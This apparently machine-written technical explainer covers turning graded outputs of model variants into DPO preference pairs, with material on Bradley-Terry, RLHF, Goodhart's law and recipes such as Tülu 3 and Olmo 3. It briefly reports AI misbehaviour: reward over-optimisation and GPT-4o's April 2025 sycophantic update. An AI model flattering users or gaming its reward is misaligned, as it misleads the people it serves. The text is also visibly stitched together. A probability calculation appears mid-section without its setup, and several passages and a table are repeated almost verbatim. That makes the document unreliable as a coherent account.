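# Training language models on evaluation scores: preference pairs from graded model variants, and what happens when the metric becomes the target

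## Background: grades, preference pairs and proxies

Preference training adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, labels the better response in each pair, and trains the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. In early systems, people supplied the labels. Now a strong language model often supplies them, and developers may use scores very similar to these labels to check whether a model is improving.

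Suppose a developer has two versions of an assistant and wants a better one. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, and another language model, prompted to act as a judge, scores each answer from 1 to 10. On a question about fixed-rate mortgages, the newer version gets an 8 and the older one a 5, so the developer saves the prompt with both answers, labeling the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer discards prompts where the scores tie. If 700 prompts remain, the developer trains the newer version on those 700 examples, without having written any answers by hand.

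The two versions are model variants: versions of a model that answer the same prompts and differ in size, training data, prompt, sampling settings or checkpoint (a saved state from some point in training). Whatever assigns the scores is the grader. A prompt with one chosen and one rejected response is a preference pair, and the model in training is the policy. The whole path looks like this:

prompts → model variants → grader → preference pairs → training → new variant

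The process becomes a loop when the developer puts the new variant back in at the second step, because the next batch of pairs then comes partly from a model already shaped by the grader's scores. A less visible loop can form if the developer takes the judge's average score as the evidence that training worked. If that average rises from 6.4 to 7.3, the answers may have improved by that much or by less, or they may have become worse in a way that raises the score.

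### Graders and the form of a grade

A grader can be a person, a rule, a reward model or an LLM judge. A rule is code that applies a fixed test, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether a final answer matches the expected string. A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. Developers train it on comparisons. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually from written instructions alone.

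Each type of grader has known drawbacks. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes rules as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. In its example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Language-model graders handle open-ended answers better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgment. Human experts remain the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive.

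Grades come in two forms. In pointwise scoring, the grader looks at one answer and returns a number, as in the mortgage example. In pairwise comparison, it looks at two answers together and picks the better one. A developer can average pointwise scores and compare them across months, provided that a 7 in March means the same as a 7 in June. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the winner was slightly or far better.

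### From one comparison to a change in the model

The usual mathematics of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality, its reward, and that the better response usually but not always wins. For a prompt x and two responses A and B:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

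Here r(x, A) is the reward of response A to prompt x, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model infers these rewards from many wins and losses; they are not the judge's marks out of ten.

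In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to the comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) over all pairs in which A won. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained model and averages the differences between their log-probabilities under the two models. Zero means the two models behave identically. At 1 nat, the trained model's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely under it as under the starting model; at 10 nats, about 22,000 times. The KL penalty keeps the trained model's output near the kind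 of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the trained model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy:

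r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the troublesome term cancels. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

A is now the chosen response and B the rejected one. π(A | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response A after prompt x, and π₀(A | x) is the same probability under the frozen starting model, called the reference. Logarithms are natural. A larger coefficient β holds the policy closer to the reference. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

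For the mortgage pair, with β at 0.1, the policy and the reference start as the same model, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If, after some training, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −3, the difference is 5, β scales it to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The pair also affects the model less, because each update is weighted by σ applied to the rejected answer's implied reward minus the chosen answer's, and this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The weight is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed it.

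Log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one also differ by 5 and so give the same loss, even though the answer the judge preferred is now about 150 times less likely than before. Nathan Lambert shows this happening in practice in *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training. In a run with the small open model OLMo 1B, the probability of the chosen responses could drift down while the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened. The lost probability has to go to other text, and the pair doesn't determine which.

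Preference pairs also omit the size of the judge's preference. DPO gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, so it treats an 8 against a 5 the same as an 8 against a 7. Offset DPO restores part of this information by requiring a wider margin where the preference is stronger. Conservative DPO instead assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

### Two other ways to use the same scores

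The developer could have discarded the rejected answers and trained the model to reproduce the chosen ones, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This raises the probability of every word in the 8-point answer, including any that kept it from scoring 10. The model learns what a fairly good answer looks like, but without the older version's 5-point answer, it has no example of what to move away from.

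The other alternative is reinforcement learning on the raw score. The policy writes new answers throughout training, the judge scores each one, and a 9 earns more reward than a 7. With DPO, the judge does all its scoring before training begins. Under reinforcement learning, it has to score text that looks less and less like the text its developer tested it on, and the policy is immediately rewarded for any answer the judge overrates.

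Learning from the model's own samples still has advantages. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The differences are much smaller on preference data, where Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. Several open recipes of late 2025, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, kept a DPO stage or a close relative. Lambert concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

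Some of the newest systems have dropped the KL penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models from 2026. In a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Part of Lambert's explanation for the trend is that rewards based on checks such as unit tests are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are. That reasoning does not apply to a judge's mark out of ten, which is a learned opinion like a reward model's output.

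### Goodhart's law and the proxy score

The judge's mark is a proxy score. The developer wants useful answers but optimises the mark because it is available. In experiments, researchers often use a more trusted measurement as a stand-in for real quality and call it the gold score.

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money the British economy would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for ending direct controls on bank credit. Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that such equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst failures almost always involved whichever definition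 of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the narrower measure, M1, stayed stable.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the wording most people cite as the original, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin came close to this wording in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern arrived at it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

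For model training the older wording is the more useful. What the developer has observed is a regularity: on answers from the two existing variants, high marks and good answers tend to go together. Training puts pressure on the marks, and the regularity may not hold for the answers that the new variant writes. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Goodhart's own explanation for 1973 was mostly that banks, free to compete, offered better interest on deposits, so that people had a new reason to hold them. (Later writers distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.)

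This failure, over-optimisation, is easily confused with overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so its score rises on those examples and falls on new ones from the same task. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, while real quality first improves and then declines. The developer in the example could test for overfitting by having the same judge mark answers to 1,000 fresh prompts. That test would miss over-optimisation because the judge's errors apply to the fresh prompts too, so the developer would need a different measurement to find it.

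OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it. The company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this reward overpowered the main ones. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in side-by-side trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

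### Reward models as metrics

A score used to train a model is mathematically no different from one used to evaluate a model. Gehrmann (2025) makes this argument in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, noting that reward models and evaluation metrics both judge the quality of generated text and aim to match human opinion. Researchers have used the same metrics for both purposes. In the 2010s they trained translation and summarisation systems directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which count word overlap with a reference text, and some of the systems produced high-scoring text that was not fluent. BLEURT appeared as an evaluation metric in 2020, and researchers tried it as a reward the following year.

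Yet the people who build the two kinds of score seldom cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning. The percentages are rough because Gehrmann sorted cited papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

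The evidence that this separation has any drawback is weaker. On the hard part of a reward-model benchmark for translation, CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better translation into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It came within a point of the best large model for translations into German, but trailed by 12 and 18 points for translations into English. In a second test, of whether a source article supports a summary, a dedicated metric beat every prompted language model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two models agreed with each other on 89% of the cases, while human raters agreed on 73%, which suggests that the models rely on similar features of the text. A developer who trains with one and checks with the other therefore gets a less independent check than using two different models suggests.

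Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law in recommending that the fields share methods and test sets but stay separate. If everyone trained and evaluated on the same few scores, there would be no independent score left for checking whether those scores still tracked quality.

The difference in true quality between two answers then has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12. If one variant is better by 1 point on average, its answer is the better one with probability

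Φ(1/2.12) ≈ 68%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Nearly a third of the labels are wrong, although the developer has ranked the variants correctly.

The grade rule goes by the difference between two marks, which also contains the noise in both and so has a standard deviation of √(4.5 + 2), or 2.55. When the variants are equally good on average, the marked difference and the true difference have a correlation of 2.12/2.55, or 0.832. They point the same way with probability

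1/2 + arcsin(0.832)/π ≈ 81%

In that case the variant rule is a coin toss. Repeating the calculation for larger differences between the variants gives:

| Mean advantage of the better variant | Variant rule correct | Grade rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 1 | 68% | 83% |
| 2 | 83% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 91% |

The variant rule becomes more accurate than going by the grader's scores when the better variant's advantage is just below 3 points, which is twice the spread within a variant. Two checkpoints of one model will rarely be that far apart, but models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters may well be. With a noisier grader, the variant rule overtakes at a smaller advantage. A developer who trusts these numbers can also combine the rules. With an advantage of 1 point, the most accurate policy is to prefer the better variant's answer unless the grader scores it more than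 0.44 points lower than the other.

The calculation makes the grade rule look better than it is, because it assumes that the grader's errors are random. Real graders have systematic biases, which don't average out. The variant rule also has a systematic problem, because any habit that distinguishes the better variant keeps appearing in the chosen responses, whether or not it is good. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Olmo 3 was more likely to agree sycophantically with users after training on only the size-labelled pairs than after training on only the judged pairs.

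A single pair of variants may also offer too little variety. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares several strong-over-weak pairings as training data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These pairings raised the model's average benchmark score by between 0.15 and 1.32 points, while the mixed preference data from OLMo 2 raised it by 3.18. The pairing that Olmo 3 relies on, a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion-parameter one, raised it by only 0.17. These results come from one small model, but they are a reason not to assume that ranking two variants correctly is enough.

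### Ties and minimum gaps

When two answers get equal marks, neither can be labelled as preferred, so developers usually drop the pair. In the example with equally good variants, a grader that rounds to whole points would produce ties on about 15% of prompts. Pairwise judges can hide ties. NVIDIA advises widening the temperature difference if the judge returns many ties, but the output format in its example allows only "A" or "B", so a judge that finds no difference must still pick a winner, and the resulting label looks like any other. That recipe always puts the high-temperature answer first, so even a slight preference for the first position would settle the ties in that variant's favour. A developer can avoid this by randomising the order.

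A minimum gap extends the same idea to near-ties. If the developer in the example keeps only pairs whose marks differ by at least 2 points, 43% of the pairs remain, and the share of correct labels rises from 81% to about 96%. But roughly 70% of the discarded pairs were also labeled correctly, so the developer loses a lot of usable data, and the remaining pairs are the easier comparisons.

Some evidence favours the hard comparisons instead. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, and training on these often matched or beat training on the full set. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. With Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, training on their selection gave a score of 20.6%, compared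 with 18.1% for the full set. With the UltraFeedback dataset, both scored 18.4%.

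## How graded outputs become preference pairs

The developer with two versions of an assistant turned 1,000 prompts into 700 pairs by preferring the response with the higher mark and dropping ties. In a full pipeline, a developer chooses prompts, samples responses, grades them, pairs them, filters the pairs and trains the model, with options at every step. The pairing step deserves the most care, because the same graded responses can produce quite different training sets, and the resulting models can differ by more than ten points on a benchmark.

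### UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

Many open preference datasets derive from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. It received all four responses in one prompt and had to give reasons for its scores.

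Marking the four responses together was meant to keep the standard consistent, and some evidence suggests it helped. A reward model trained partly on these marks agreed with human raters on 65.2% of a set of unseen comparisons. One trained on a single overall mark, which GPT-4 gave each response separately, agreed on 62.0%. The two models performed about equally on three other datasets, and the experiment can't separate the effect of joint marking from that of splitting quality into four aspects.

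If all the strong models in the pool wrote in one style and all the weak ones in another, a model trained on the pairs would learn style along with quality. Cui and colleagues therefore included several sizes of the same model family, so that the same style appeared in both good and bad answers.

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data, built on this pipeline in *Tulu 3* (2024). Its steps were as follows:

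1. Take prompts from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, plus new ones from the same sources.
2. Sample responses from four models per prompt. For some prompts, one response comes from the model that the developer is about to train. Researchers call such responses on-policy.
3. Have GPT-4o mark each response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects, and average the marks.
4. Make the response with the highest average the chosen one, and pick the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.
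5. Train with DPO.

If the four averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.75, the response with 4.5 is always the chosen one, but the quality gap can be 0.5, 1.25 or 1.75, depending on which response is rejected. With four responses per prompt and four scores per response, 250,000 prompts require a million responses and four million scores. The final mix held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

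The training step used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens (word fragments). Graders tend to prefer long answers, and in the standard DPO loss a long answer can build up a large log-ratio just by having more tokens.

The institute also compared five judges by having each label the same 10,000 prompts. The models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the benchmarks, so using a cheaper judge lowered performance very little. Adding unique prompts mattered more than the choice of judge. It raised average performance, whereas combining the four UltraFeedback responses in extra ways did not, even though that increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000. On-policy responses also improved performance.

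For prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required format, the team used a program to check the responses that GPT-4o had preferred. Only about 26,000 of some 66,000 obeyed the constraints. Oddly, removing the rest raised the instruction-following score by only one point and slightly lowered the average, so the team trained on the unfiltered set. Apparently, a chosen response can be useful for training even if it breaks the constraints.

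### Recipes since 2025

Neither pipeline is still in use, partly because models got better. For its next generation of models, the institute put a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models into the same pipeline. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the resulting pairs brought no gain over the older preference data and could even make the model worse. The team guessed that most models in the pool had become so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed. It then made sure that each set of responses always included some from weaker models, and it used the worst response as the rejected one. The team calls these changes critical to the quality of the pairs.

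GPT-4.1 judged only about half of the new data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 judged pairs, 10,000 multi-turn conversations, and 125,000 pairs that no judge compared. In those unjudged pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, all 200,000 pairs came from two such models, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to fill a pool. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), labelling by model size worked as well as using the Tülu 3 data.

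The Olmo 3 team filtered only the chosen responses in each pair, removing those that mentioned other AI developers or dealt with irrelevant topics. It left the rejected responses alone because a bad one may provide the contrast that training needs. It also removed prompts that overlapped with its evaluation sets.

These pairs were still in use in September 2026, when the developers of Instella-MoE trained their model on a set from Olmo 3. The model routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt that left the model less accurate than before DPO. Accuracy recovered after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a conventional model, so a drop in accuracy after DPO does not necessarily mean that the pairs are bad.

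NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a much smaller recipe, close to the two-variant case. One 30-billion-parameter model answers every prompt twice, once at temperature 0.9 and once at 0.3 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). The same model then picks the better answer, which becomes the chosen response. The default run makes 100 pairs.

### Labelling by grade or by variant

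The Olmo 3 data mixes two labelling rules. Under the grade rule, the grader picks the chosen answer for each prompt, so it can come from either variant. Under the variant rule, the developer determines which variant is better on average and always prefers its answer, even on prompts where that variant did worse.

A small calculation shows how often each rule is right. Suppose that the true quality of an answer varies around its variant's mean with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the grader adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each mark. All of these quantities are independent and follow normal distributions. The difference in true quality between two answers then has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12. If one variant is better by 1 point on average, its answer is the better one with probability

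Φ(1/2.12) ≈ 68%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Nearly a third of the labels are wrong, although the developer has ranked the variants correctly.

The grade rule goes by the difference between two marks, which also contains the noise in both and so has a standard deviation of √(4.5 + 2), or 2.55. When the variants are equally good on average, the marked difference and the true difference have a correlation of 2.12/2.55, or 0.832. They point the same way with probability

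1/2 + arcsin(0.832)/π ≈ 81%

In that case the variant rule is a coin toss. Repeating the calculation for larger differences between the variants gives:

| Mean advantage of the better variant | Variant rule correct | Grade rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 1 | 68% | 83% |
| 2 | 83% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 91% |

The variant rule becomes the more accurate one when the better variant's advantage reaches just under 3 points, twice the spread within a variant. Two checkpoints of one model will rarely differ that much, but models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters may well do so. The threshold is lower when the grader is noisier. A developer who trusts these numbers can also combine the rules. With an advantage of 1 point, the most accurate policy is to prefer the better variant's answer unless the grader scores it more than 0.44 points below the other.

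The calculation makes the grade rule look better than it is by assuming that the grader's errors are random. Real graders have systematic biases, which don't average out. The variant rule has a systematic problem too, because it repeatedly favors any habit that distinguishes the better variant, whether or not the habit is good. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Olmo 3 was more likely to agree sycophantically with users after training on only the size-labelled pairs than after training on only the judged pairs.

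A single pair of variants may also offer too little variety. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares several strong-over-weak pairings as training data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pairings raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.15 to 1.32 points, while the mixed preference data from OLMo 2 raised it by 3.18. The pairing that Olmo 3 relies on, a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion-parameter one, raised it by only 0.17. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that ranking two variants correctly may not be enough.

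### Ties and minimum gaps

When two outputs get equal marks, neither can be labelled as preferred, so developers usually drop the pair. In the example with equally good variants, a grader that rounds to whole points would produce ties on about 15% of prompts. Pairwise judges can hide ties. NVIDIA advises widening the temperature difference if the judge returns many ties, but the output format in its example allows only "A" or "B", so a judge that finds no difference still has to pick a winner, and the resulting label looks like any other. Since the high-temperature answer always comes first in that recipe, even a slight bias towards the first position would settle ties in favour of the high-temperature variant. A developer can avoid this by randomising the order.

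A minimum gap extends the same idea to near-ties. If the developer in the example keeps only pairs whose marks differ by at least 2 points, 43% of the pairs remain, and the share of correct labels rises from 81% to about 96%. But roughly 70% of the discarded pairs were also labeled correctly, so the developer loses a lot of usable data and is left with the easier comparisons.

Some evidence favours the hard comparisons instead. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. Training on these pairs often matched or beat training on the full set. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with a baseline's. On Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the model trained on the selected pairs scored 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the model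 trained on the full set. On UltraFeedback, both models scored 18.4%.

They calculated their gap from an already aligned model and its predecessor, using the difference in log-ratios that appears in the DPO loss, rather than from the grader's marks. A small gap means that the aligned model barely separated the chosen response from the rejected one, or ranked them the other way round. A pair can easily have a wide gap in marks and a small log-ratio gap, so a developer could require the first and still favour pairs that are difficult for a model. One worry is that mislabelled pairs would tend to rank among the most difficult. The benefit is also smaller than the headline result suggests, because a random 10% of the Skywork data already scored 19.6%. Across the four datasets, the selection beat a random one by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

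### Putting the gap into the loss

Instead of discarding close pairs, a developer can ask less of them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a term Δ inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α log(score of A − score of B)

Here m is the quantity inside σ in ordinary DPO, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen response A and the rejected response B. The coefficient α sets the strength of the offset, and when α is zero the method is ordinary DPO. Pairs with equal scores must be excluded because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

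For the mortgage answers, with marks of 8 and 5, the ordinary loss had fallen to 0.47 when m reached 0.5. With α at 1, the offset is log 3, or 1.10, which raises the loss to 1.04. The pair's weight in the next update rises from 0.38 to 0.65, so training keeps increasing m. For marks of 8 and 7, the offset is log 1, or zero, and the loss is the ordinary one. A gap below 1 gives a negative offset, which lowers the loss for a given m. The result therefore depends on the units of the score, and the same answers marked out of 100 would get much larger offsets.

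The offset helped most when pairs were scarce. In an experiment on making a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic, ordinary DPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset version's result. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the offsets came from human marks on a seven-point scale, Amini and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two methods at five sampling temperatures. On only 100 test posts, the offset version won between 48% and 62% of the time, which is weak evidence of an advantage. The method also assumes the size of the grader's preference is accurate, so a confident mistake gets more weight than under DPO.

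### Which samples to pair

When a reward model does the grading, a developer can sample hundreds of responses per prompt from one model. The obvious plan is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this plan on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the main test was the win rate on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

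Taking more samples per prompt did not reliably improve scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20 and 43.0% with 60. An additional run with 400 samples scored 42.0%. The Llama base model's scores fluctuated, and both Mistral models' scores eventually declined.

To look for the cause, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They then picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. The seven positions allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response has the higher reward. They trained four models on each pairing, for a total of 84.

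Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ did best in most cases. It took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual method with 5 samples. Pairing the highest-scoring response with μ − 2σ did equally well at 48.1%, but pairing it with the lowest-scoring response gave only 43.1%, so the extreme rejected response caused the drop. Narrow gaps did even worse, with μ + 2σ and μ + σ giving 34.6%, though this was still well above the model's 23.8% before training.

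Xiao and colleagues attribute the trouble with using the very worst response as the rejected one to the size of the reward gap. The gap between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed rewards grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and they argue that the DPO loss is already close to zero for such a wide gap, so the model fits outliers and learns little else. Training on highest-against-lowest pairs did reach the lowest loss, but it did not give the best results. However, the derivation is loose because it puts the reward model's scores into a loss that contains only the policy's log-ratios. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 answers has an obvious fault, and the model learns to avoid a fault it rarely has.

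For practical use, they recommend taking the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed rewards it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean on average. This difference mattered little in the run with 400 samples, where pairing the highest response with one at μ − 2σ, μ − σ or μ gave 49.1%, 48.3% and 48.2%. Results dropped sharply when the rejected response was the lowest one (42.0%) or one at μ + σ (42.3%).

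The 3-point gain is less certain than that pattern. An earlier team had already reported 48.2% for the same model using ordinary DPO with the best and worst of five samples, which equals the result from the best of the 21 pairings. The benchmark is also scored by an LLM judge, so a reward model selected the pairs and another model's preferences determined whether they had worked. On tests with known answers, the recommended method did about as well with 5 samples as with 200. It scored 76.9% and 77.3% respectively on school mathematics, and 61.4% both times on science questions. As far as these tests show, the extra sampling made answers more appealing to a judge without making the model more capable.

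Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, agree that the rejected response matters little within a broad range, but find that the chosen one matters a lot. They collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from its supervised checkpoint. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response always rejected, moving the chosen response up from fourth place to first raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always chosen, moving the rejected one down from second place to last raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%. Better chosen responses also improved scores on tests with known answers, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score rose from 61.4% to 64.8%, which makes the evidence stronger than a result on AlpacaEval alone.

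Pan and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. At about the same gap, better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points. A wider gap added 3.0 and 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were also somewhat better. With identical chosen responses and different rejected ones, the wider gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points.

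They also offer a theoretical reason. If chosen responses come from a distribution π_c and rejected ones independently from π_r, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

Where chosen responses are rare, the ratio is small for many choices of rejected responses, so changing the rejected ones has little effect there. Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses limit what the model can achieve, but the formula doesn't establish this in general. The clearest support is the case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, because the optimal policy then matches the chosen distribution exactly. At a more typical β of 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the optimal policy exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected responses instead of copying the chosen ones.

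The Olmo 3 team's finding that it needed worse rejected responses is consistent with this. Its pool had become so uniform that many pairs had hardly any contrast. Once a pair has enough contrast, improving the chosen response helps more than making the rejected one worse.

### Making a pair by revision

Two independently written responses differ in many ways. One may be longer, better organised and more polite as well as more accurate, and a model trained with DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid this with contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), which builds each pair from one response. The model in training answers the prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected response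 and the revision becomes the chosen one. In their example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and keeps the original outline.

The CLAIR paper compared its method with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The pairs were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4-turbo as both judge and reviser. The main test, MixEval-Hard, consists of questions with known answers. CLAIR produced the largest improvement, 7.65 points, but only with a new loss function that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. With plain DPO, CLAIR gained 0.55 points, while having the judge pick between two of the model's own answers gained 4.0.

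Those figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which favours lucky checkpoints. CLAIR with the new loss gained an average of 2.9 points across all checkpoints. On a second set of questions, its best result was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for the judged pairs with the same loss. Minimal revisions look useful, but a developer who uses them with ordinary DPO may see little benefit.

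The Tülu 3 team built controlled pairs differently for prompts with several constraints. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint, and the team used the response to the rewritten prompt as the rejected response to the original. Training on nearly 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions but had little effect on its average score.

The remaining comparison in the CLAIR experiments is a warning about the variant rule. For each prompt, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, even the best checkpoint scored 5 points below the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-4-turbo answers improved the model by up to 2.45 points, so the answers were good enough to learn from, and the drop came from pairing them with the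 model's own.

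## What a model learns from the gap between two variants

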